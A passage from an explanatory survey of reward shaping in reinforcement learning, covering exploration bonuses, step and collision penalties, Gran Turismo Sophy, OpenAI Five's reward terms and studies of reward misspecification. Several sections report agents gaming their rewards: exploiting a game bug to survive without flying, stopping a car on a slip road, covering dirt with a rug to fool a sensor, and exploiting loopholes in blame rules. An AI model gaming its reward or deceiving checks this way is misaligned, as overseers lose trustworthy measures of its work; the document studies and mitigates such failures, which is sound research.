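A designer can gradually reduce the weight of a bonus to zero, so that the last part of training uses only the game's reward and the best policy is again the original one. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that this works only by removing the bonus from part of training, so the designer has to trade its benefits against its side effects. If the bonus fades before the agent has found the game's reward, the agent has nothing to learn from, but if it fades late, the agent has little time to unlearn whatever the bonus taught it. Using a small constant weight instead also reduces both the help and the distraction, and it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

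Their alternative, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), is the method that cancels the accumulated bonus at the end of each episode. Let Fₜ be the bonus at step t of an episode with N steps. For the discounted total to be zero, the deduction on the last step must be

F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₁, with n = N.

The proof that potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) preserves the best policies assumes that the bonus at each step does not depend on the agent's later actions. In two small grid worlds, PBIM kept agents from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases they also learned faster.

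The powers of γ in this formula make the deduction impractically large in long games. With γ = 0.99 and a 640-step episode, taking back a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a deduction of about 615. In the Pokémon Red experiments, γ was 0.997 and the shortest episodes lasted 10,240 steps, so the deduction would be about 23 trillion, which is too large for any learning algorithm to use sensibly.

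Taking back each bonus sooner would keep the deductions smaller. Forbes and colleagues later placed PBIM in a wider family of corrections called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). Bahrpeyma explains that these corrections can depend on the full history of bonuses but still require a game divided into episodes.

### How far bonuses changed play in small mazes

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much exploration bonuses change both how an agent plays and how much reward it earns. They used MiniGrid, a set of small mazes in which the agent sees only nearby squares and earns a reward only for finishing, with a larger reward for finishing sooner. Earlier experiments often used tasks that agents cannot learn without a bonus, which leaves no normal behaviour for comparison. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues therefore looked for mazes that agents could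 learn without one.

The experiments tested three bonuses: a visit count, ICM, and "max entropy", which rewards the agent for choosing actions unpredictably. Agents trained with each bonus, both in its plain form and with GRM, and with no bonus, using ten runs for each combination on five maps. Training took 1,000 rounds of 128 frames in each of 16 copies of the game, or about 2 million frames, although the paper also gives totals of 10 million and 20.48 million.

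To compare behaviour, the researchers ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps on ten layouts and counted how often it stood on each square. They then added up the absolute differences between its counts and those of the agent without a bonus, and divided by 5,000. This measure, called policy divergence, is 0 for identical counts and 2 for agents that share no squares. Half the divergence is the share of time the two agents spent on different squares, so a divergence of 0.40 means 20 per cent of their time.

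The table gives the divergence for each plain bonus, followed by the same bonus with GRM.

| Bonus | DoorKey (8×8) | Empty room | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Max entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

The plain bonuses shifted between 14 and 50 per cent of agents' time to different places. GRM reduced the divergence in only five of the twelve comparisons, and the average was almost the same with it (0.60) as without it (0.59). This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the best policies.

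The bonuses may not have caused all of the divergence. Two agents without a bonus could easily learn different routes, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues did not report how much such agents differed. They also tuned the weight of each bonus by hand. On FourRooms and RedBlueDoors, the visit-count bonus had a weight of 1 in its plain form but 0.05 and 0.1 with GRM, so those comparisons do not isolate the effect of GRM.

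Bonuses sometimes improved agents' behaviour. Agents without a bonus failed to learn RedBlueDoors in two of ten runs, while those with a plain visit count or ICM learned it every time. With max entropy, agents opened the red door but seemed to ignore the blue one, and adding GRM partly fixed this. In FourRooms, most bonuses lowered the average reward, apparently because agents spent too long searching rooms. On a larger DoorKey map, only agents with a visit count learned the task. They did so in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

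Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the side effects may be less harmful than earlier papers suggest. That conclusion is reasonable for these mazes, but they chose a weight separately for each bonus and map, which would take a great deal of computing time in a game where one training run takes days.

### A limited bonus that still stopped agents learning

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a bonus is safe if an agent can earn only a small amount of it. The experiments used MiniGrid and a reward based on three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows over time and falls when the agent satisfies it. The reward at each step is the decrease in the sum of their squares. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting sum minus the final sum, so no policy can earn more than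 the starting sum, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. Finishing the maze still earned more than any policy that did not finish, on all 200 layouts Metoyer checked. The best approach was to use the reset once or twice and then finish, but the agents' choices stayed close to random. The agents therefore failed because of the learning process, not because the best policy had changed. In one DoorKey setting, subtracting 0.1 points for each use of the reset restored learning in every run.

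A second paper, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used 1,560 training runs to search for a better reward of this type. On a maze left out of the search, the chosen reward worked better than a per-episode novelty bonus or no bonus, but agents mastered the maze in only 4 of 20 runs. With a reward designed around that maze's key and locked door, they mastered it in all 20. Adding the reset action to DoorKey cut the average success rate over training from 83 to 14 per cent. The action was not available during the search, so the search could not have favoured rewards that still worked with it.

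## Experiments that change a penalty or a weight

In one of Metoyer's mazes, a penalty of 0.1 points for each use of the reset action restored learning. Penalties are harder to set in longer games because an agent can avoid them in more ways, including by ending the game.

### What step, death and collision penalties do to the best policy

Suppose an agent pays c points for every step and D points for dying, which ends the episode. If it expects to need n more steps and can earn nothing on the way, carrying on costs cn and dying at once costs D. Dying is therefore the better choice when

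cn > D.

With a step penalty of c = 0.01 and n = 5,000 steps left, the agent loses 50 points by carrying on, so a death penalty of D = 20 would not keep it alive. Avoiding one death is worth at most D/c steps, which is 2,000 here.

A reward for finishing changes the calculation. Suppose the agent finishes with probability p, earning R, and otherwise dies after the same number of steps. Carrying on is then worth pR − (1 − p)D − cn, which beats dying at once when

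p(R + D) > cn.

If R is 100 and the other numbers stay the same, playing on is better than dying immediately only if p exceeds 50/120, or about 42 per cent. A skilled agent should play on, but a new agent that almost never finishes does better by dying immediately. If it learns to do so, it never gets the practice that would raise p. Training can therefore fail even though the best policy is to finish the game.

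At γ = 0.997, discounting limits the total of the step penalties to c/(1 − γ), or 3.3 points in this example, so a death penalty of 20 easily outweighs them. But discounting also favours delay. Postponing death by one step reduces the discounted death penalty by 20 × 0.003 = 0.06 points and adds a step penalty of only 0.01, so the best policy for an agent that is bound to lose is to stall.

If the agent has no influence over when the episode ends, a step penalty subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and doesn't change how the policies rank. But in the Pokémon Red episodes of Pleines and colleagues, each completed event adds 2,048 steps. Without discounting, a step penalty of 0.001 would subtract 2.05 points over those extra steps, slightly more than the 2 points the event earns. Some step penalties apply only in certain situations, such as the Dota 2 penalty for leaving the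 assigned part of the map, and the agent can avoid these without finishing any sooner.

A collision usually leaves the agent in the game, so the agent can weigh the penalty against the points it might gain by taking a risk. If a manoeuvre gains B points and causes a collision with probability q, it is worth attempting when B > qK, where K is the collision penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several ways of setting K for self-driving cars. The simplest is a fixed penalty for any collision, while others increase it with damage or speed. Under a fixed penalty, an agent that can't avoid a crash has no reason to brake, since a light touch is penalised as much as a heavy impact. Near misses go unpenalised, so some designers also penalise being only a few seconds from a collision.

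In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask (2026) used random penalties to produce a varied population of simulated drivers. Each driver has a coefficient C between 0 and 1, and loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another car at v metres per second. At 20 metres per second and C = 0.4, the penalty is 1.2 points, nearly as much as the reward for five waypoints. If C is 0.5 or more, the collision also ends the run. This adds to the penalty if the driver would have gained more points than it lost over the rest of the run, but reduces it if the driver would have lost more than it gained.

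### Penalties for going round in circles

Mudireddy and Patibandla trained agents on three tasks from the opening of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle against the player's rival. Their early agents paced between two tiles or kept pressing the same button. They pressed A in about 32 per cent of their actions, did nothing in 28 per cent, and moved in only 27 per cent.

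The agent earned small rewards for pacing back and forth, because the published design gives it 0.2 points for each tile it moves, wherever it goes. Mudireddy and Patibandla kept this reward and added penalties that grow with repetition. An agent loses 0.1 points after pressing the same button three times in a row and a further 0.2 after more than five presses. It also loses a small amount for visiting a tile more than three times in an episode, and a larger amount after five visits. The program checks the last 20 actions for repeated patterns and the latest positions for small circles, and penalises both. Breaking out of a pattern earns a small bonus, which could in principle encourage an agent to start patterns in order to break them.

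Mudireddy and Patibandla compared 1,000 episodes before and after adding the loop penalties. The share of looping episodes fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent. They counted an episode as looping if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. Almost the same behaviours trigger the penalties, so the result is good evidence that the agent responded to the penalties but weak evidence that it played better.

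The finished system left the house in about 65 per cent of episodes, reached the grass in about 60 per cent and won the battle in about 50 per cent. Mudireddy and Patibandla give no success rates without the penalties, so it is unclear from these figures whether the penalties helped.

The penalties for repeated buttons have a similar problem. Movement rose to 68 per cent of actions, but Mudireddy and Patibandla had also removed the Start and Select buttons, which may explain part of the change. They also report that the entropy of the agent's actions, a measure of their variety, rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits. The 1.21 figure is inconsistent with their published shares of actions, which would give at least 1.92 bits even if every movement went in one direction and all the remaining actions were presses of a single button.

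Their first penalties were about ten times larger and made training collapse. They published no results for the failed version, but rough arithmetic makes their account plausible. In the grass task, one version of the agent visited about 34 tiles in 164 steps, which earns 51 points at 1.5 points for each new tile. A 0.2-point penalty on a third of the steps would subtract 11 points, leaving a clear reward for exploring. A 2-point penalty on the same steps would subtract 109, more than twice what the agent earned by exploring.

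Even mild penalties can discourage useful behaviour. A player has to press A repeatedly to get through dialogue, but the agent is penalised for repeated presses. Mudireddy and Patibandla mention that a person may have to step in during dialogue when they test the agent. They don't explain why, but the penalty may be partly responsible.

Some of the repetition came from the agent's lack of memory rather than from the reward. When Mudireddy and Patibandla gave the agent a map of the tiles it had visited as an extra input, it visited 48 different tiles per episode instead of 34. An agent that cannot remember where it has been will retrace its steps under almost any reward, and penalising it for doing so does not help it identify which tiles to avoid.

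### Wrong weights and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards and scored them on a true reward the agents never received. The four simulated tasks were controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane up a river and shooting enemies.

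Four of the proxies measured the right things but gave one of them the wrong weight, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Another four used a different measure, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and the last monitored only part of the road. Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Of those five, only one had a wrong weight, while three used a different measure. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about what to measure than about exactly how to weight it.

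Four of the five declines were sudden, and all four were in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, slightly slowing the traffic behind them. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road and never merged, which tests on small networks alone would not have revealed. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but average commuting time also rose because the stopped car never arrived.

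Results in Riverraid were more mixed. In one version, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving and penalised it for shooting, then used the game's ordinary score as the true reward. Shooting enemies earns points, but agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. Some agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of a level while the game keeps running, which let them earn the survival reward without flying anywhere.

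In the other Riverraid version, the true reward was for surviving and flying smoothly, and the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. Larger networks did no harm here. With longer training, both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. So a weight that looks safe in one training run may not be safe in a longer one.

Pan and colleagues also found that a proxy can correlate well with the true reward and still teach the agent the wrong behaviour. They tested several programs designed to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each program scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

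Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested a remedy on these tasks in *Correlated Proxies*. They started with an acceptable base policy and penalised the agent for visiting situations that this policy rarely reaches. In the traffic task, the base policy was a model of human driving, which would seldom leave a car standing on a slip road. Agents trained this way earned more true reward than the base policy in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, and in a language-model task. To use this method in a long game, the designer would first need a policy that already plays acceptably well, and the penalty would also discourage good strategies that this policy never tries.

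*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method that automates the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. A judge compares the agent's play with that of a reference policy, and a neural network learns a correction to add to the proxy reward. Where the proxy ranked two runs wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse run, so it mostly learns penalties. On tasks from Pan and colleagues' benchmark, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The judge in these experiments was a mathematical model of a person's choices, and real people might be less consistent.

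### Timid and aggressive driving in Gran Turismo

Designers adjusted the penalties for Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for the PlayStation racing game, until it could compete with experts. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) rewarded the agent for each metre of progress and for gaining ground on nearby cars. Losing ground carried an equal penalty, so the agent could not build up reward by passing the same car repeatedly.

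An agent trained with a constant penalty per step, a simpler way to encourage speed, "did not learn to complete the track", according to an early draft of the paper quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File*. This is the usual problem with a sparse reward, since every policy that fails to finish receives the same total penalty.

Across five training runs, an agent penalised for leaving the track averaged 114.47 seconds in solo laps on one track and stayed within bounds on 98 per cent of laps. Without the penalty, it averaged 115.07 seconds and stayed within bounds on 90 per cent. A penalty for breaking a rule can therefore make an agent faster, perhaps because it steers training away from shortcuts that do not save time.

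Collisions were much harder to handle because human stewards judge who is to blame for a crash, but the agent received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team first penalised every collision, whoever caused it. The agent braked around other cars and gave way when they approached. To demonstrate the effect, the team trained another agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

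The team next tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. It had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so it wrote rules by hand. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without a penalty. In an internal test just over a week before its first public race in July 2021, the agent was pushing opponents out of the way. The testers warned that stewards would disqualify it from a real event.

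In the remaining week, the team combined the two approaches. The agent received a small penalty for any contact and a larger one for running into the car ahead, proportional to the square of the difference in speed. The penalty for hitting a car at a relative speed of 20 metres per second was therefore 100 times the penalty at 2 metres per second. On the fastest track, a third penalty covered collisions that the agent had probably caused. The small penalty closed the loopholes, and the others punished bad driving without making the agent avoid all contact.

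Sophy lost to the human team in July, 86 points to 70, and had two collision infractions to the team's one. In October, after further changes to its training, it won 104 to 52.

A penalty for any contact no longer made the agent timid, which Sony AI credits to better driving skills and better training opponents. The rule B > qK shows why these would matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pass earns 10 points and a collision loses 150. An agent that crashes in 10 per cent of attempts expects to lose 15 points to collisions per attempt, so it should stay back. If it improves until it crashes in only 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 3 points and it should pass. The right size for a penalty can therefore change during training, even if the designer's goals stay the same.

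The choice of opponents had a similar effect. Sony AI trained five agents against each of three sets of opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers later caused many collisions, because they had not learned to handle other opponents. Agents that trained against aggressive drivers avoided other cars and raced poorly. Agents that trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents performed best.

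Wurman and colleagues also removed parts of the collision penalty and retrained. The agents became more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting. This is good evidence that the penalties mattered, but the agent that raced also depended on how the team selected policies. They saved thousands of policies during training, filtered them by lap times and collisions, and had a committee choose among the best. On the final track, Sophy used one policy for the chaotic start and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

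Later Gran Turismo agents use similar penalties. The solo agent in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) loses reward for touching walls, so that it does not bounce off them to turn quickly. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) again combines a fixed collision penalty with one that depends on speed.

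Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write the reward terms and choose their weights. Agents from three of ten runs finished higher than Sophy on average. By adjusting only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all the generated rewards agree closely with one of the best. This suggests that the rewards had similar terms and that the weights probably explain a good deal of the difference in results. All ten runs included comments from a person, and in each the final agent stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track. Without those comments, the final agent did so in only three of ten runs.

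### Penalties compared with hard constraints

A penalty sets an exchange rate between two things the designer cares about. If a collision costs 150 points, an agent that can gain 200 by causing one should do so. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit d and asks for the policy with

the highest expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d.

For example, a designer might limit the average number of collisions per race. A common training method subtracts λ times the number of collisions from the reward, raising λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is safely below. With λ fixed, this is an ordinary penalty. Adjusting λ during training means the designer doesn't have to guess how much to penalize each collision, but because the limit applies to the average, the agent can still collide many times in one race if it has few or no collisions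 in most others.

A stricter approach is to make the unwanted action impossible, as the person blocking the Road Runner agent's moves tried to do. Mudireddy and Patibandla did this by removing the Start and Select buttons. An agent without these buttons cannot waste time in the Start menu, whatever its rewards. But it also cannot open the menu later in the game, when it needs to teach a Pokémon a move such as Cut.

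*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* provides a small controlled test of these ideas. A robot has 40 steps to clean four pieces of dirt from a five-by-five grid. The true reward counts pieces delivered to a bin, while the proxy comes from a sensor that counts squares with no visible dirt. The robot can fool the sensor by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking it up and never delivering it. Each covered piece adds 1 to the cost, and so does a piece that the robot is still carrying at the end. Every piece that disappears from view is therefore either delivered or counted as a cost:

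pieces hidden from the sensor = pieces delivered + cost.

A robot trained only on the sensor reading covered two pieces and delivered none. With a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, the robot covered none and delivered two. It was still carrying a third at the end, although the paper says its policy does not abandon pieces this way.

Despite the title, this experiment used a fixed penalty and no hard limit. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the first robot. The demonstrations therefore seem to account for much of the second robot's higher true reward. With one layout and one reported test of each robot, the experiment can't separate the effect of the demonstrations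 from that of the penalty.

The timing of the penalty may also have weakened it. Picking up dirt earns 1 point immediately, but the penalty for keeping it comes only at the end of the episode. At the study's discount factor of 0.95, a 2-point penalty 30 steps away reduces the return by only 2 × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.43. An agent that picked up a piece early and never delivered it therefore still gained a small net reward, although delivering it earned more.

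A hard limit on the cost would give a stronger guarantee. If the cost can never exceed K, the number of pieces the robot delivers in every episode must be at least the number it hides from the sensor minus K. The paper proves this but does not train a robot under such a limit. A program could easily block the rug after K uses. Abandonment is harder to prevent because its cost arises on the last step, when it is too late to reach the bin.

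The guarantee also depends on a cost that captures every way of cheating, which is possible on a grid with four pieces of dirt. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained training only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Gran Turismo supports their objection, because Sony's hand-written rules for blame missed some of the collisions that the agent caused. A strict limit on the collisions the rules did catch would not have prevented the ones they missed.

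## What the builders of the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents reported

Sony's racing agent exploited loopholes in the company's hand-written rules for assigning blame. OpenAI relied far more heavily on hand-written rewards for its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five. The agent trained for ten months and beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019. DeepMind rewarded its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, mainly according to whether it won or lost, and the agent reached the game's top league the same year.

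### The weights in OpenAI Five's reward

OpenAI Five's reward has 21 terms, covering events that Dota 2 players generally agree are good or bad. The table gives the main ones, as Berner and colleagues list them. Each of the five heroes receives the full amount of a team reward, while a solo reward goes to only one hero.

| Event | Weight | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
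| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Taking the Aegis | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Team |
| Hero's death | −1 | Solo |
| Change in health, from dead to full | 2 | Solo |
| Gold gained | 0.006 per unit | Solo |
| Experience gained | 0.002 per point | Solo |
| Last hit | −0.16 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Solo |

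The courier carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. The Aegis is an item that revives its holder once, and a team gets it by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral monster.

Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base, and the player who strikes the final blow on an enemy creep earns gold for this "last hit". Good players work hard to get last hits. The agent already receives reward for the gold and experience that a last hit brings, but Berner and colleagues considered that reward too high, so they gave the last hit itself a negative weight. This lowers the total to about 0.4, so the gold and experience must be worth about 0.56.

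The −0.6 for killing an enemy hero works the same way. The reward for 100 gold from a kill already offsets the deduction, before counting experience. A separate deduction let the team make kills less attractive without lowering the reward for gold from other sources.

The health term penalises losses as well as rewarding gains, unlike the healing reward in Pokémon Red, so a hero can't build up reward by getting hurt and recovering. It also treats health as more valuable when little is left. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a health score of

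x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴,

and the reward is the change in this score. Dropping from full health to 90 per cent costs 0.10 points, and dropping from 20 to 10 per cent costs 0.35. Berner and colleagues set this function once and never tuned it.

### What the three adjustments prevent

The team then adjusted these raw rewards in three ways. First, it subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. OpenAI explains that this stops the agents from finding ways for both sides to gain. During training, both teams usually run the same policy, and they could both collect gold by leaving each other alone. If every hero earned 500 gold a minute (an invented figure), a ten-minute truce would bring each one 30 points, six times the reward for winning. After the subtraction, each hero gets nothing from the truce, and a team gains only by getting ahead. Losing the game now reduces a team's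 reward by 5 points, because the winners' reward is subtracted from the losers' total.

The second adjustment deals with the growing power of the heroes. A hero that struggles to kill one creep early in the game may later kill many with a single attack, so the late game produces much more reward. Berner and colleagues found that without a correction, training concentrates on the late game and neglects the opening. They therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

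0.6^(T/10),

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. The factor is 0.6 at ten minutes, 0.216 at 30 and about 0.13 at 40. A barracks that falls after 30 minutes is worth 1.3 points instead of 6, while a win is still worth 5.

This scaling also weakens an incentive that the subtraction leaves in place. A team that is ahead could put off winning in order to widen its lead in gold. Suppose that, after 30 minutes, each of its heroes is earning 200 gold a minute more than the enemy heroes. One more minute of this adds

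200 × 0.006 × 0.216 ≈ 0.26 points.

With the five-minute half-life that OpenAI used in 2018, delaying the win by a minute reduces its value by 5 × (1 − 0.5^(1/5)) ≈ 0.65 points, so the team should finish the game. Without the scaling, the team would earn 1.2 points in the extra minute and should wait.

The third adjustment, which OpenAI called team spirit, sets how far the heroes share their rewards. If ρᵢ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the average over its team, the hero receives

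rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where the team spirit τ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0 it keeps the whole point. At τ = 0.3 it gets 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06, and at τ = 1 all five get 0.2.

Low team spirit makes teammates compete. Gershgorn (2018) reported in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* that bots initially given individual rewards learned to steal kills from each other, and began to work together when OpenAI increased the team's share of the reward. When rewards are fully shared, a hero gains nothing extra by landing the final blow itself.

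High team spirit has a different drawback, which matters most at the start of training. At a team spirit of 1, a hero that has just learned to hit a creep gets only a fifth of the reward for it, mixed with a fifth of whatever its four teammates earned by acting almost at random. This makes it harder for the algorithm to work out which actions were good, so OpenAI raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over the course of training.

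Berner and colleagues tested fixed values of team spirit early in training. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning roughly 80 per cent of games. Below a rating of 125, agents with no team spirit learned fastest. Agents with values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and 0.5 was the best value at ratings of 150 and 175. The team expected full reward sharing to work best later, since it matches the real goal, but the experiment stopped too early to show this.

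The heroes' teamwork may have come as much from what they could observe as from the reward. In *Dota 2 Five*, Irpan (2018) was at first surprised that a single number was enough to produce cooperation, because the heroes could not send each other messages. He then noted that each hero sees the position, health and abilities of all its teammates at every step, and can work out from the changes what they have just done.

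### Problems that the reward did not solve

The team introduced the penalty for being in the wrong lane because, at one stage, all five heroes preferred to stay together in one of the three lanes, the paths that connect the two bases, and fight anyone who came. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the gold and experience available in the other lanes. The team began assigning each hero at random to some of the lanes and penalised it if it left them before a randomly chosen time in the game. Seven seconds in the wrong lane reduced a hero's reward slightly more than dying did.

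Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the lane assignments, found little difference, and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. Most of the other terms were never tested this way, so some of them may also have had little effect.

Early in training, the Dota 2 heroes were too weak to kill the monster Roshan, so they learned to avoid it and kept doing so once they were strong enough. Whidden's Pokémon agent similarly avoided Pokémon Centers after one bad experience. A larger reward probably would not have fixed the Roshan problem, because an agent that never fights Roshan can't discover that taking the Aegis from it earns as much as winning the game. The team instead set Roshan's health randomly in each training game, between zero and the normal amount, so that even weak heroes sometimes killed it.

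OpenAI also used a reward that turned out to be unnecessary with enough training. Its earlier agent for one-against-one games needed to learn creep blocking, which means walking in front of friendly creeps to slow them down. *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that the team trained this skill separately, with a special reward, because blocking happens before the opponent appears. Later, a team member left a model for two-against-two games training while he was on holiday, and it learned to block creeps without any reward for doing so.

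### Training on wins alone

OpenAI trained two agents without any of these added rewards. One of them, which played one-against-one games, learned about ten times more slowly than usual. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best agent, and its progress stalled for a while midway through training.

The five-hero version reached a rating of 155. A bot with hand-written rules, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, rated about 100 to 105 on the same scale, so the agent beat it consistently. Berner and colleagues found this surprising. The ratings of 70 and 155 come from different games and different sets of opponents, so they don't show that the five-hero agent was better.

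The normal agent's discount factor at the time, γ = 0.9993, makes a win 20,000 steps away worth less than a millionth of its full value. That is harmless when other rewards arrive every few seconds, but it would leave an agent rewarded only for winning with almost no reason to play the opening well. For the five-hero experiment, the team therefore raised γ to 0.99996, which keeps about 45 per cent of the value.

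Even so, the agent played the opening poorly. Berner and colleagues watched its games and judged that it had learned to coordinate fights mainly late in a match. An early decision affects the result, but so do thousands of later decisions by ten heroes, which makes the early decision's effect hard for the algorithm to isolate.

The win-only agent also needed far more games than the normal agent to reach the same skill, and it finished about 100 rating points below the version that beat the world champions. It trained on a much smaller scale, so win-only training might be able to reach a higher rating. But Berner and colleagues write that the added rewards were important for successful training, and the win-only agent's slow learning supports that claim.

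### The level-25 bug and how easily rewards fail

In June 2018, OpenAI disclosed a serious mistake in the code behind its victories over amateur players. A hero received a large negative reward for reaching level 25, even though higher levels make a hero stronger.

In *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, Jsevillamol (2021) used this bug to question the common view that goals are brittle because an agent that optimises a slightly wrong goal will amplify the error. OpenAI Five played well even though its reward was badly wrong in one respect. Jsevillamol called the example "hardly conclusive" and suggested experiments that distort a reward by increasing amounts until the agent's behaviour breaks down.

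The rest of the project gives this argument some support. Berner and colleagues write that their initial choice of rewards, which they later changed only slightly, "worked fairly well". OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the agent lost both its games against top players at that tournament in August. The team then enlarged the network and trained for several more months, and the agent beat the world champions with much the same reward. The reward therefore can't have been what held it back in August. The team also had some evidence to guide its initial choice, since its one-against-one agent had already learned from rewards for winning, health and last hits in 2017.

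The bug is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the penalty may rarely have applied. Level 25 was the highest level at the time, and heroes usually reach it only in long games. The four games OpenAI Five won at an internal event on June 6, 2018 lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. An agent could also avoid the penalty by winning sooner, which its designers wanted. OpenAI Five did attack early and constantly in this period, but OpenAI attributed that style to a rule giving each hero its own courier, which kept the heroes supplied with healing items.

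It's also unclear how much harm the bug did. OpenAI compared training runs before and after fixing it, but fixed other bugs at the same time, including rare crashes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty.

A user called Pattern, replying to Jsevillamol's post, points to the many shaping rewards. Most of the reward's 21 terms come from what experienced players know about the game, and they overlap because a winning team usually has more gold, experience and towers. If one term is wrong, many others still reward progress towards winning. In CoastRunners, the boat's whole reward was one misleading score, so there were no other terms to offset the error.

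The reward for winning gave further protection, especially late in the game. With full team spirit, a hero's death after 30 minutes reduces each team member's reward by 0.2 × 0.216 ≈ 0.04 points. The difference between winning and losing is 10 points. If we ignore discounting and the enemy's gain from the kill, the team should sacrifice a hero whenever this raises its chance of winning by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Pokémon Red agents had no comparable reward for finishing the game, so nothing in their reward offset the incentive to farm healing.

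Playing against itself also exposed the agent to opponents that could punish some bad habits. In August 2017, OpenAI noticed that its one-against-one bot was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. The bot was luring its opponents into attacking recklessly. With more training, the opponents learned to counter the trick and the behaviour disappeared. But an opponent trained on the same reward can make the same mistake. If both sides avoid level 25, neither has a stronger hero to punish the other, so self-play offers less protection against this kind of error.

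The team could also tell when something went wrong because it rated the agent against a fixed set of opponents roughly every two hours, which measured winning separately from the shaped reward. Someone training an agent on a game with no such test might take much longer to notice a bad reward.

Even with these safeguards, the reward was not a perfect guide to winning. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member set 128 of its learned numbers to zero. The new version won about 55 per cent of its games against the old one but earned about the same shaped reward. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because it did not noticeably raise the reward. The gap between reward and winning was fairly small at this point.

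A more serious failure appeared when the team trained a second agent from scratch after the victory over OG. Once the agent began to use an item called Divine Rapier, both its reward and its skill fell. When the team banned the item, the agent's skill continued to improve. Divine Rapier is powerful, but its owner drops it on death and an enemy can pick it up. The original agent had coped with it, perhaps because the team introduced it only after raising team spirit, the degree to which heroes share rewards, to 1. Berner and colleagues suggest that with less sharing, the item made each hero's reward too unpredictable to learn from. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a reward can work in one training run and fail in another because the designer introduced parts of the game in a different order.

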